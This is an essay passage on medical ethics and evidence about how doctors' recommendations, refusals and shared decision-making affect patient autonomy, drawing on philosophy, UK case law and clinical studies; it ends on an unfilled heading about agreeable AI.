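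All four doctors are treating the same woman on the same evidence, but one is for chemotherapy, one gives no opinion, one is against it and one recommends a trial.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They argue that people can reflect on their desires and revise them, whereas the informative model treats a patient's values as fixed. Under the interpretive model, a doctor helps patients discover their values but never questions them, although doctors routinely urge smokers to care more about their health. Emanuel and Emanuel accept, however, that a doctor may act paternalistically in an emergency, give only information at a walk-in centre where they will never see the patient again, or use the interpretive model with a patient torn between two clear wishes. One such patient had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned, and then relapsed a few months before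 the birth of her first grandchild.

Critics of the deliberative model say that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, and that the advice a patient gets shouldn't depend on which doctor she sees. Emanuel and Emanuel reply that patients often choose doctors for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who does few prenatal tests. But this helps only patients who can choose their doctor and know what each one thinks. Emanuel and Emanuel also argue that persuading isn't imposing, and cite Plato's contrast between the doctor who gives slaves orders and the doctor who talks with free men until he has persuaded them. The distinction is fair, but the appeal to future patients still goes rather far, because the woman with cancer came about her own illness and may find it hard to tell her doctor that she would rather not be altruistic.

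### Why a list of options may not be enough

In the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 1996, the physicians Timothy Quill and Howard Brody criticised what they called the "independent choice" model, in which a doctor sets out options and odds but withholds his experience and recommendation so as not to influence the patient. They argued that this model confuses independence with autonomy. A patient can be free of her doctor's influence and still choose badly because she lacks what he has learned from treating hundreds of people like her. In their view, a doctor who only lists the options abandons her when she needs his judgement.

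Quill and Brody called their alternative "enhanced autonomy". The doctor learns what matters to the patient, openly recommends an option and gives his reasons. If the two disagree, they discuss it, and he may try to change her mind, but she decides. Their argument parallels the one against strict self-reliance.

Whether listing the options amounts to abandonment depends on what the patient wants. Shinkunas, Klipowicz and Carlisle (2020), in *Shared decision making in surgery*, retell a physician's story about a man with heart disease. She had explained his treatment options and was about to recommend one when he stopped her and asked for time to decide alone. "I had informed him," she wrote. "But had I been his doctor?" She probably had, because she was ready to advise him and he declined. Quill and Brody's patient is never offered advice.

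Julian Savulescu, who later helped to design the artificial moral advisor, went further in 1995. He wrote that a doctor should be an "argument-provider" as well as a provider of facts (quoted in Fleisje 2023, *Paternalistic persuasion*). He argued that practising medicine always involves value judgements, so a doctor who offers only facts is hiding part of what he does. Patients can also misjudge what is valuable, and their choices may then fail to express their autonomy. The doctor should therefore work out what would be best for the patient, all things considered, and argue for it rationally without imposing it. Savulescu called this "rational non-interventional paternalism", though it would not count as paternalism under Dworkin's definition, because the doctor does not interfere.

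Madder, an anaesthetist, replied in *Existential autonomy* that the model undermines the importance of patients' own choices. Madder thinks doctors should say which course is medically best and then only help patients to choose. Savulescu's doctor also leaves the choice to the patient, so the disagreement is about what the doctor should judge. Madder's doctor could tell the woman with breast cancer which treatment offers the best chance of survival, and Savulescu's could add that she would be wrong to spend months on chemotherapy while dealing with a new job and a divorce. This extra advice may be more useful to her, but it is about her own life, which she knows much better than the doctor does.

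### Whether recommending is already pressure

Some ethicists reject all of these proposals. According to Shinkunas and colleagues, these ethicists believe that even subtle attempts to sway a patient's decision fail to respect her autonomy. A patient may be frightened and in pain, and she depends on the person advising her, so a doctor's mild preference may feel like an instruction.

Fleisje's recordings from a Norwegian hospital show how easily this could happen. In one, a doctor recommends a caesarean to a pregnant woman whose earlier surgery puts her at risk of a ruptured uterus. He stresses that this is only advice and that the staff will try to arrange a vaginal birth if she really wants one. But he tells her that she wouldn't be doing anything "very wrong" in wanting it, which suggests it would be slightly wrong. She chooses the caesarean. Fleisje allows that a bare recommendation can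 sometimes control a patient more than an argument that corrects her mistakes.

Respecting a patient's autonomy can't mean avoiding all influence if a doctor's silence also influences her, and Simkulet's *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit* gives good reason to think it does. Suppose a patient with rabies can't decide whether to have the vaccine that will save her life. A doctor who expresses no preference lets her think the options are about equally good, so she doesn't understand her situation and can't give informed consent. Simkulet argues that when one option is far better, recommending it is part of telling the truth.

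Simkulet objects to nudges, which he defines as ways of predictably changing someone's behaviour without removing options or giving reasons. He criticises one proposal that would let doctors give a patient so much relevant detail that she gets frustrated and accepts the first option offered. A recommendation differs because it gives her a reason to choose an option, which is that someone with medical knowledge and concern for her welfare thinks it best. The rabies example is an easy case, however. For the woman deciding about chemotherapy, the doctor's silence might correctly convey that neither choice is clearly better, so under Simkulet's argument the doctor may make a recommendation but need not.

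How a doctor responds to a patient's resistance may matter more than whether he recommends at all. Fleisje reviewed about 200 recorded consultations, found ten in which patients were reluctant to follow the doctor's suggestion, and used three of them to distinguish recommending, convincing and persuading. The caesarean is her example of recommending. In her terms, a doctor convinces a patient who comes to want the treatment, and persuades one who agrees to it while still not wanting it. Her "persuading" is therefore close to wearing someone down, and what philosophers call rational persuasion is closer to her "convincing".

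In her example of convincing, a woman with bowel cancer has to choose between two equally effective drug combinations. The doctor suggests the one that can cause numbness, because the patient's history makes diarrhoea from the other especially risky. The patient prefers the other, since an earlier doctor told her numbness can leave people incapacitated. The doctor explains how to limit the numbness and how serious diarrhoea can become, and the patient changes her mind. She also says the doctor is the one with the competence and experience, so she may have been relying on the doctor as much as on the reasons.

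In the third case, a man about to have a kidney stone operation wants a general anaesthetic because he dreads both the needle of a spinal block and being awake. The doctor asks about his fears, offers sedatives and pain relief, and argues for the spinal block, but the man still prefers to be unconscious. She says the spinal block is worth trying. When he asks again about a general anaesthetic, she tells him that the drugs would stop his breathing, "which is actually scary in itself", and he hesitantly agrees to the spinal block.

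Fleisje considers this paternalistic because the doctor, for the patient's own good, refused to accept his preference as decisive. She thinks dismissing his preference is less serious than the risk that he gets a needle in the spine that he doesn't want. One could object that he did consent and could have held out. That objection is weaker if the doctor would have arranged the general anaesthetic had he held out but never said so, because he then gave way without knowing that he had a choice. Fleisje concludes that doctors should not press a reluctant patient lightly, but not that they should never do it.

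Patients differ in how much guidance they want. Shinkunas and colleagues reviewed 74 articles on decisions about surgery. Patients favoured sharing the decision in 54 per cent of the articles, guidance from the surgeon in 35 per cent and deciding independently in 11 per cent. These percentages count articles, not patients, and many of the studies concerned breast cancer. The answers may also be less clear than they look. In one study, most women with breast cancer said in a survey that they preferred to share the decision, but in interviews many of them said they felt overwhelmed and wanted more guidance. In another, patients let their surgeons decide but felt the decisions were their own, partly because they could have refused.

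### The steps of shared decision-making

Shared decision-making tries to give doctor and patient each a proper part in the decision. Emanuel and Emanuel complained that early versions did so in name only. The doctor supplied the facts and the patient supplied the values, which is the informative model again. Cathy Charles, Amiram Gafni and Tim Whelan gave a fuller account in 1997 and 1999. Engelsma (2023), in *Sharing a medical decision*, summarises its three stages:

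1. In the information stage, the doctor describes the illness, the options and their risks, and the patient describes her circumstances, goals and fears.
2. In the deliberation stage, they discuss and weigh their treatment preferences.
3. In the decision stage, they settle on a treatment or fail to agree.

A recommendation belongs in the second stage, where the doctor's preference is one of the things under discussion. By then the patient has heard about the alternatives and told the doctor what she cares about.

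In 2012, Glyn Elwyn and colleagues turned the idea into a guide for consultations. They called its steps "choice talk", "option talk" and "decision talk", and in a 2017 revision they replaced the first with "team talk".

| Step | What the doctor does | Where a recommendation may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Choice talk or team talk | Explains that there is more than one reasonable option, offers support and asks about the patient's goals | Usually not yet. If the patient says "just tell me what to do", the doctor can promise a view and first describe the options |
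| Option talk | Checks what the patient knows, lists the options and compares their benefits and harms | Only in the choice of options to list, which is already a professional judgement |
| Decision talk | Asks what matters most to the patient, helps her reach a decision and offers to review it | Here, if she wants guidance, with reasons tied to what she has said |

Waiting to give a recommendation protects the patient's thinking. A patient who hears the doctor's favourite first may judge every other option against it. If she has already begun to form her own preference, she can compare it with the doctor's. This differs from the Socratic refusal to answer, because the doctor tells her that he will give his view later. Waiting would be pointless with rabies, where there is only one reasonable option.

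### When doctor and patient favour different treatments

A consultation can follow all of these steps and still end in disagreement. Charles and colleagues consider a decision shared only if the doctor and the patient both accept the treatment, though the doctor may accept it while believing that another would have been better. Gregory Makoul and Marla Clayman, who reviewed definitions of shared decision-making, treat agreement as an ideal rather than a requirement.

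Engelsma distinguishes the process of making a decision from the decision itself. A doctor who does all the talking may propose exactly what the patient wants, so an unshared process can end in a shared decision. Two people can also deliberate well together and reach a decision that one of them dislikes. Engelsma then asks what makes a decision more or less shared. In his example, a doctor and a patient with appendicitis choose option D out of five. Each ranks the options and scores them from 1 to 5.

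| | Doctor's view of D | Patient's view of D | Sum of ranking points | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 2nd, score 3 | 3rd, score 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Second case | 3rd, score 4 | 3rd, score 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

An option earns five ranking points for first place, four for second and so on. By rankings, the first decision is slightly more shared. By scores, the second is much more shared, because each person likes D as much as their favourite, or almost as much. Engelsma concludes that both measures matter, along with four others: how similar the two rankings are, how similar the scores are, how much the parties give up in total, and how evenly they divide the sacrifice. He leaves open how to weight the six measures.

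Engelsma also argues that respect for autonomy can require a shared decision as well as a shared process. A patient who wants a say may take part fully in the discussion and still end up with the treatment that the doctor likes most and she likes least. He calls that outcome paternalistic, which seems right.

But the example shows only that the patient's preference must count, not that the doctor's must. Suppose the patient rates one treatment 5 and the doctor rates it 2, while both rate another treatment 3. Their ratings are more similar for the second, but if the first is medically acceptable, choosing the second to make the decision more shared would give the patient a less preferred treatment to satisfy the doctor. Engelsma accepts that a highly shared decision need not be the morally right one. Makoul and Clayman's position seems better for a doctor who disagrees with the patient. She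 can try to reach agreement and, if that fails, help the patient carry out a reasonable choice that she would not have made herself.

### What law and professional guidance require

British law once largely let doctors decide what to tell patients, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would have said as much or as little. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 per cent chance that the baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, even though Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician thought serious harm was unlikely, and that women who heard about the risk would ask for caesareans, which she didn't consider in their interests. The baby's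 shoulders did stick, and a lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks in a recommended treatment and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A patient may decline to hear about risks, and a doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. But doctors may not use that exception to prevent a choice they consider unwise. The ruling does not stop doctors from making recommendations, so Montgomery's obstetrician could have described the risk and then argued against a caesarean.

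In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court gave doctors more say over the list of options. A doctor need not discuss a treatment she judges unreasonable for the patient, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports her judgement. But once she has identified the reasonable options, she can't leave one out because she prefers another.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, covers recommendations in guidance that took effect in November 2020. A doctor who recommends an option must explain why and describe the reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. She must not pressure the patient to accept her advice. If a patient's choice seems out of character, the doctor may check that he has understood, but she may not assume he lacks the capacity to decide just because she thinks the decision is unwise.

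The Mental Capacity Act 2005 lays down the same rule for England and Wales. An adult with capacity can refuse treatment for any reason or none, even if he will die without it. Separate legislation makes an exception for some treatment for mental disorder. Otherwise, a doctor who treats him despite his refusal acts unlawfully, though she may still argue with him. In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal accepted that other people may persuade a patient, even strongly, but held that his decision isn't valid if their influence has overborne his will. The judges asked whether a patient really means what he says or is only saying it for a quiet life. That case concerned a refusal, but the consent of the man with the kidney stone raises much the same doubt.

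A patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to demand it. In the *Burke* case of 2005, the Court of Appeal held that a patient can't require a doctor to give a treatment that the doctor believes is against the patient's clinical needs. *What moral weight should patient‐led demand have in clinical decisions* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion on ethical grounds. Some fertility patients want several embryos transferred at once to avoid paying for more cycles, but the medical risks are serious enough that a doctor should not agree solely because they ask. Under the General Medical Council's guidance, a doctor who receives such a request should first explore the patient's reasons, which may show that the treatment would serve his needs. If she still thinks it would not, she should decline to provide it, explain why, and tell him about other options, including his right to a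 second opinion.

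## What happens when clinicians recommend, warn or refuse

British and American law assumes that a doctor can recommend a treatment and still leave the decision with the patient. Researchers have tested this by measuring how far a recommendation moves people away from the treatment they first preferred. They have also recorded consultations and sent in actors posing as patients to find out how doctors disagree with patients and how patients respond.

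### How far a recommendation moves people

In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers an online questionnaire about imaginary illnesses. In every scenario, one choice was obviously better for the patient's health, and the doctor recommended it, advised against it or gave no advice. When the doctor advised against the better choice, participants moved away from what they chose without advice. They risked nothing by following the doctor. Some may also have assumed that the doctor knew something the questionnaire left out, which would often be a sensible assumption in a real clinic.

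Mendel and colleagues tested a similar conflict in hospital patients, 102 with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis. Each patient chose between two hypothetical drugs, then received a fictitious clinician's recommendation for the other one. About 48 per cent of the patients with schizophrenia and 26 per cent of those with multiple sclerosis switched. Every patient received contrary advice, so the study can't show how many would have switched simply because they were asked again. But the patients who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who kept their first choice, which suggests that many had not come to prefer the recommended drug.

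Those decisions were hypothetical. *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) followed 257 men with early prostate cancer at four American veterans' hospitals. The men could have surgery or radiation, which can damage sexual and urinary function, or active surveillance, which means regular tests and living with an untreated cancer. Before seeing a urologist, each man read a decision aid, a guide to the options, and said which treatments he might have if diagnosed with cancer. The researchers then recorded the appointment, scored the urologist's recommendation and checked the man's records to see which treatment he received. The main analysis included 211 of the men.

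| Urologist's recommendation | Men | Had surgery or radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery or radiation | 118 | 97 (82%) |
| Neutral | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| Active surveillance | 37 | 2 (5%) |

The men's earlier preferences had no detectable relation to the treatment they received (p = 0.80). Scherr and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict treatment from each man's age and Gleason score, which grades how aggressive a tumour looks. Adding the urologist's recommendation greatly improved the predictions, but adding the man's preferences, anxiety about cancer and interest in sex did not. The recommendations followed age and Gleason score. Only two of the 41 men who had initially preferred surveillance had a urologist who recommended it. Urologists asked how important sex was to the patient in 12 per cent of appointments.

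One objection is that the men stated their preferences before they had a diagnosis. A man who favoured surveillance may reasonably change his mind on learning that his tumour is aggressive. This explanation works less well for men with the lower Gleason score of 6. Urologists recommended surgery or radiation to about 75 per cent of the younger men in that group, although American guidelines at the time treated surveillance as a reasonable option for them. A second objection is that most of the urologists were still in training, and more experienced ones might have asked more questions.

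*Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions*, in Urology Times, reports a similar result from a later study of 250 men. Christopher Saigal and colleagues used a decision aid to sort the men into those who cared most about a quick recovery, those who cared most about a longer life and those with balanced concerns. These priorities did not predict who had active treatment, but the doctor's recommendation did. Even so, the men reported high satisfaction and little conflict over their decisions. The researchers suggest that doctors may have considered preferences in ways the software couldn't detect. Patients may also be satisfied with decisions that their priorities had little influence on, in which case satisfaction is poor evidence that their preferences counted.

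In studies like these, a recommendation and a treatment may be correlated because both depend on something the researchers didn't measure. Random assignment removes that problem. In *The impact of a physician’s recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) asked 201 people, nearly all university students, to imagine they had torn the anterior cruciate ligament in a knee. For most people with this injury, surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well. Participants read about both treatments and marked their preference on a scale from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy). They then watched a video in which a doctor explained the treatments, told them to decide by their own preferences and recommended one of the two.

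The groups' preferences were similar before the video. Afterwards, the group whose doctor recommended surgery averaged 3.51 and the group whose doctor recommended physiotherapy averaged 5.64, a gap of more than two points on a scale that spans six. Telling people to follow their own preferences didn't cancel the effect of the recommendation. However, the injury was imaginary, and participants couldn't question the doctor in the video. The researchers also excluded people who couldn't remember which treatment the doctor had recommended, which may have made the effect look somewhat larger.

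### Learning, relying and complying

A patient may accept a recommendation because she has learned something, such as a side effect she hadn't considered. She may instead rely on the doctor, perhaps with good reason. Or she may comply only because she was urged to, while still preferring another treatment. Her medical records will look the same in each case, so a study that records only the final choice can't show whether the recommendation informed her judgement or overrode it.

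In the knee experiment, everyone heard the same information about the two treatments, so the gap between the groups must have come from the recommendation. But when Meinhardt and colleagues asked participants for the most important reason behind their decision, 38 per cent named the information from the consultation and only 30 per cent the recommendation. Some people probably think they have learned something when they have really relied on the doctor.

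Few of them seem to have merely complied, because their attitudes changed as well as their choices. People whose doctor recommended surgery rated surgery at 4.35 out of 7 on average, while those whose doctor recommended physiotherapy rated it at 3.39. But certainty and satisfaction rose less when the doctor's recommendation went against the person's earlier attitude. Mendel's patients, who were ill themselves and had long experience of doctors, seem more likely to have merely complied.

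Trust seems to affect how much people rely on a doctor. *Relationships as Medicine* studied 1,166 men with early prostate cancer and found that the influence of a doctor's recommendation depended on the quality of the relationship between patient and doctor. Patients may rely on doctors who have earned their trust, or they may find it harder to refuse a doctor they like.

Recordings of consultations sometimes show a patient simply going along with the doctor. *How do patients make decisions in the context of a multidisciplinary team* describes a man with head and neck cancer whose surgeon tells him that a meeting of specialists has settled on radiotherapy. The surgeon admits that he disagreed, and offers to consider other options if the man has reservations. The man twice answers that he will do as the surgeon says. Then his daughter asks whether he would have to come in every day, because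 he is a bad traveller, and he admits that the journeys make him tense. The surgeon worries that he might abandon the treatment halfway, which would be dangerous. The man had a good reason to hesitate, which he had not mentioned in either of his earlier answers.

A second recording, in *Exploring how patients respond to GP recommendations for mental health treatment*, shows a patient gradually giving in. The patient says that they don't think counselling would help. The GP asks how they would know without trying it, and returns to the subject after checking their blood pressure. The patient agrees when the GP asks them only to think about it, and later accepts some information to take away. They may have started to see the point of counselling or wanted the conversation to end.

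### When patients ask for a recommendation

If recommendations have this much influence, a careful doctor might prefer not to make them. *What would you recommend doctor?* (Sherlock, Wood and colleagues, 2019) examines a breast cancer clinic in Wales where the staff had trained in shared decision-making and usually avoided recommending a treatment. The researchers recorded two consultations with each of 25 women who, like Emanuel and Emanuel's patient, could have either the whole breast or only the lump removed. Eight of the women, or their partners, asked the clinician to recommend a treatment or to make the decision.

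Only one clinician made a recommendation, after saying that he could only give information. The others replied that the treatments were equally effective, that different women want different things or that the important thing was how the patient felt. One surgeon laughed and said, "Well we don't recommend." The patient then apologised for asking a silly question. Another patient tried five times to hand over the decision. She told her surgeon that he was the specialist and ought to say which treatment was better for her, and he replied that unfortunately he couldn't decide for her.

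People sometimes heard a recommendation when the clinicians were being neutral. One woman's partner told the surgeon, "what you're telling me is take as much as you can away", and the surgeon began to deny it. When an adviser gives no opinion, people may look for one in what he does say, and they can't ask him to justify a view he doesn't hold.

Sherlock and colleagues conclude that a doctor can recommend a treatment when asked, as long as:

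- the patient understands that her own input matters;
- she has heard and understood the advantages and drawbacks of every option;
- the doctor has properly explored her concerns and preferences.

These conditions are sensible, but the study didn't test them. It covered eight patients at one clinic and examined how people talked, so it can't show whether the women who got no recommendation made better choices or felt abandoned. Being recorded may also have made clinicians more reluctant to recommend anything.

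What the patient asks also matters. Scherr and colleagues cite an experiment by Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) in which 698 physicians considered a treatment decision about avian influenza. When they imagined being the patient, 62.9 per cent chose the option with a higher death rate but less risk of lasting harm to survivors. Only 48.5 per cent recommended it when advising a patient. If a patient asks what the doctor would do and the doctor answers with a recommendation, it may differ from what the doctor would choose personally.

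### Saying no to a request

Doctors face the opposite pressure when a patient asks for a particular drug. In an experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2014), 192 primary care doctors watched randomly assigned videos of patients with sciatica or knee arthritis. About 20 per cent of the sciatica patients who asked for oxycodone, a strong opioid, would have received it, compared with 1 per cent of those who made no specific request. Doctors generally shouldn't prescribe strong opioids for a new case of sciatica. About half of the arthritis patients who asked for Celebrex would have received it, compared with a quarter of those who didn't ask. The patients had the same symptoms whether or not they asked, so most of the extra prescriptions look like doctors deferring to the request.

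Doctors have reason to expect trouble if they refuse. Anthony Jerant and colleagues surveyed patients after 1,319 visits to an American clinic. Patients made at least one request in 68 per cent of visits, and clinicians agreed to 85.2 per cent of the 1,691 requests, according to I.M. Matters (2017). The Hospitalist lists how far satisfaction fell, in percentile points, when they said no:

| Refused request | Fall in satisfaction |
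|---|---|
| New drug other than a painkiller or antibiotic | 20.4 |
| Referral to a specialist | 19.8 |
| Pain medication | 10.7 |
| Laboratory test | 9.2 |

In a telephone survey quoted by Healthcare Economist, 27 of the 194 people whose doctor had refused them a drug they had seen advertised (13.9 per cent) switched doctors. Neither this survey nor Jerant's study compared justified refusals with unjustified ones. 2 Minute Medicine's *Clinician denial of certain patient requests linked with decreased satisfaction* notes that Jerant's team worked at a single centre and had no information on whether the requested care was worth having.

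How a doctor refuses also matters. Debora Paterniti and colleagues trained 18 middle-aged white women to pose as patients, and they made 298 unannounced visits to 152 physicians in California and New York (I.M. Matters, 2010). The women asked for an antidepressant in 199 visits, and the doctor didn't prescribe one in 88 of those. HealthDay's *Doctors Have Many Ways to Say 'No'* reports that only five doctors simply refused. In 53 visits the doctor worked from the patient's perspective, by asking why she had made the request, suggesting another explanation for her symptoms or referring her to a mental health specialist. Most of the other doctors ordered tests or offered something to help her sleep.

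The women were more satisfied when the doctor had worked from their perspective, and Time describes outright rejection as the approach to avoid. But the women were acting and knew how the study worked, and there were only five plain refusals, too few to show much about their effect. The researchers didn't tell doctors how to refuse, so those who explored a patient's reasons may also have been more pleasant in other ways, and the women may have been responding to that.

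*Media, messages, and medication*, a review, describes three things a doctor can offer in place of the requested drug: another diagnosis or treatment, agreement to the patient's choice if the doctor's own hasn't worked by a certain date, or a promise to call and check on her. The conditional agreement leaves the patient with the most control, because she knows what the doctor thinks and can still act on her own choice. For example, a doctor might write an antibiotic prescription and ask her not to fill it if she starts to improve by Wednesday. Offering another diagnosis depends more on the doctor's honesty. If he tells her that her tiredness comes from stress just to end the argument, he is managing her rather than giving her a reason he believes.

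Patients can also be happy with an unexplained refusal. The doctors in *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs* usually explained the harms, but they sometimes referred patients to another practitioner. This saved time without annoying anyone, but it could lead to needless tests and treatment, and the patient still hadn't heard why the first doctor objected.

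*Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health‐care encounters*, a review of recorded conversations, finds that clinicians who meet resistance may keep pressing, or may offer a lower dose, an equivalent treatment or the choice of no treatment. These changes can be reasonable responses to what the patient has said, rather than deference. But in two of the reviewed publications, doctors diagnosed children with viral infections, which antibiotics don't treat, and then prescribed antibiotics because the parents resisted, although the doctors had learned nothing new about the infection from that resistance.

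### Asking permission or announcing a plan

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that the psychologist William Miller first developed for people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks what the person already knows, asks permission before offering information or advice, and asks what the person makes of it. In 1993 Miller and two colleagues compared a confrontational style with a more sympathetic one in a trial of 42 problem drinkers. Drinking fell by similar amounts under both styles, but the confrontational counsellors met more resistance. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. Counsellors may have confronted their most stubborn clients hardest, so confrontation may not have caused the later drinking.

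The method has since spread to other areas of medicine. In 2013, Brad Lundahl and colleagues pooled 48 randomised trials with 9,618 patients and found that motivational interviewing raised the odds of a good outcome by about 55 per cent over the comparison treatments. If half of the comparison patients improved, about 61 per cent would improve with motivational interviewing. The trials tested the whole method, so they don't show how much asking permission contributes. The counsellor usually has a goal, such as less drinking, and success in the trials included progress towards that goal. This helps someone who wants to drink less with her own aim, but the same techniques might not do so for a patient choosing between two equally good operations.

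Research on vaccines, by contrast, supports being more direct. Douglas Opel and colleagues filmed 111 conversations about childhood vaccines between parents and 16 clinicians in the Seattle area, and deliberately included many hesitant parents. Most clinicians used a presumptive opening, announcing that the child was due for some shots. Others used a participatory opening, asking what the parent wanted to do about shots. Among parents who were asked, 83 per cent resisted, compared with 26 per cent of those who heard the announcement. When parents resisted, half the clinicians repeated their recommendation, and 47 per cent of the parents they pressed then agreed.

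Clinicians may have used the open question with parents who already seemed doubtful. Noel Brewer and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by randomly assigning clinics in North Carolina to three groups. They trained one group to announce that a child was due for the HPV vaccine, which protects against several cancers, and another to open a conversation about it. The third group received no training. Six months later, coverage among 11- and 12-year-olds had risen 5.4 percentage points more in the announcement clinics than in the untrained ones. Conversation training made no clear difference.

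These results show that announcements get more children vaccinated, which is good for the children, but not that they help parents think. An announcement presents vaccination as normal and makes refusing slightly awkward, but it gives no reason for the vaccine. In a further analysis of the Seattle recordings, parents who were asked the open question were less likely to accept the vaccines but more likely to rate the visit highly, so which approach was better depends on whether the standard is uptake or the parents' experience. Neither measure shows which parents understood more when they left.

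### What decision aids add

Decision aids give patients information about their options outside the pressure of a conversation, and often ask them to rate what matters to them. The Cochrane review of these aids, updated by Dawn Stacey and colleagues in 2024, covered 209 trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who received usual care. Those who used an aid were also about 75 per cent more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although only 21 trials measured this. Clinicians were less likely to control the decision when patients used an aid.

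These trials come closest to measuring autonomy when they assess whether a choice is informed and fits the person's values, and the result is encouraging. But decision aids do little to offset a doctor's influence. Every man in Scherr's study read one before his appointment, yet the urologist's recommendation predicted his treatment and his own preference did not.

Recent trials mostly measure how people feel about deciding. In *A randomized controlled trial to evaluate innovative decision support*, which concerned fall prevention, patients who received support averaged 27.4 on a scale of decisional conflict, compared with 39.1 for the others. They were also more satisfied with the communication, but their beliefs about their medication did not change significantly. The support may have helped them act on beliefs they already held, or it may have made them more comfortable without changing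 their thinking. *Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid* also found less decisional conflict among patients with small growths in the lung, and the researchers suggest that better knowledge was part of the reason.

The effects of training doctors have been harder to assess. In *A systematic review of shared decision making training programs for general practitioners*, two studies found a large gain in patients' satisfaction with the consultation. One study found little difference in decisional conflict, and another found little difference in regret.

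### Steering under the name of sharing

A doctor can follow every step of shared decision-making and still have chosen the treatment beforehand. *In Absentia* studied the meetings in which hospital specialists discuss cancer patients who aren't in the room. Many cases seemed to allow several treatments, and the specialists sometimes said so, but the written recommendation nearly always named only one. They rarely mentioned what a patient wanted, and when they did, it usually made no difference. The doctor who later meets the patient may want to share the decision, but the specialists have already ruled out the other options.

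Doctors can also steer patients during the conversation itself. In recordings from the 1960s, doctors mainly told patients what to take, according to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*. Doctors now more often make suggestions or list options, but they can narrow a list by hinting at a preference, ruling options out or arguing for one of them. Hinting is worse than arguing openly because the patient may think the list is neutral.

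Friendly wording that presents a decision as shared can support patients, but it can also make it harder for them to object. Sherlock and colleagues advise doctors to say things like "we can decide together" so that patients feel supported. They also cite research by Robertson and colleagues, in which general practitioners who were short of time used this sort of "partnership talk" to counter resistance and invite agreement.

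The urologists in Scherr's study were open with patients, and most explained all three treatments thoroughly, but they recommended one without finding out what the patient cared about. Their advice may still have contained a value judgement that neither they nor the patient noticed, about how much sexual function is worth giving up for a longer life.

Doctors who admit a bias can make patients more likely to follow the biased advice. Sunita Sah, Angela Fagerlin and Peter Ubel studied surgeons who told men with prostate cancer that surgeons tend to favour surgery. University of Utah Health (2016) reports that patients trusted these surgeons more and were more likely to have surgery. These surgeons also recommended surgery more strongly, which could explain part of the difference, but the researchers found the same pattern in a randomised experiment. Fagerlin still considers such disclosures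 valuable and thinks doctors should plan them carefully. Disclosures probably work better when the doctor also tells the patient what a radiation specialist would say.

### Order, wording and reasons

Most guidance tells doctors to ask about a patient's preferences before recommending anything. None of the experiments above randomly assigned doctors to recommend before or after asking, so the evidence for this order is indirect. Scherr's results show that advice can miss a patient's concerns entirely when nobody asks about them, and the knee experiment shows that the advice will still influence her decision. Asking first should at least help doctors relate their advice to her concerns.

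Meinhardt and colleagues go further and suggest that a doctor might learn the patient's preference before deciding whether to recommend anything. They note that people feel most certain and satisfied when the doctor agrees with them. But a doctor who spoke up only when she agreed would make patients more confident without ever correcting them. When she disagrees, the patient may have to feel some discomfort to hear something useful.

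The trials show that wording clearly affects what people do and how they feel about it. An announcement raises vaccine uptake, and a refusal that starts from the patient's concerns leaves her happier than a blunt one. The trials provide much less evidence on whether any of these phrases helps a person reason.

Giving reasons has the strongest philosophical case but has rarely been tested directly. Meinhardt and colleagues want doctors to explain every recommendation, because patients may otherwise assume that it rests on facts the doctor hasn't shared. Their experiment didn't compare explained advice with unexplained advice. *Dual attitudes toward doctors*, a randomised trial, did vary the explanation. Participants were more satisfied with shared decisions than with decisions the doctor made alone, but the gap was smaller when the doctor gave an empathic explanation, so such an explanation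 can make people more satisfied with a decision they had no say in.

Researchers could also test how reasons affect understanding, but they often measure another outcome. *Do individual or societal consequences matter more?* compares an imaginary doctor who says that antibiotics disrupt the gut with one who says that they contribute to resistance and one who says neither. The researchers then ask participants how strongly they expect antibiotics. A participant might expect them less because she understood the argument, or because she sensed that the doctor disapproves.

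Some trials come closer to measuring autonomy. In *Personal preferences and discordant prostate cancer treatment choice in an intervention trial*, Bosco, Halpenny and Berry (2012) checked whether men's treatments fitted their wishes to avoid particular side effects. For example, radiation counted as a match for a man who worried about his sexual function. But a match doesn't show whether the man worked it out himself or his doctor did it for him. To find out, researchers would have to ask patients some weeks later why they chose the treatment, what spoke against it and whether they had felt free to refuse.

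## What an agreeable AI does to its users' judgement

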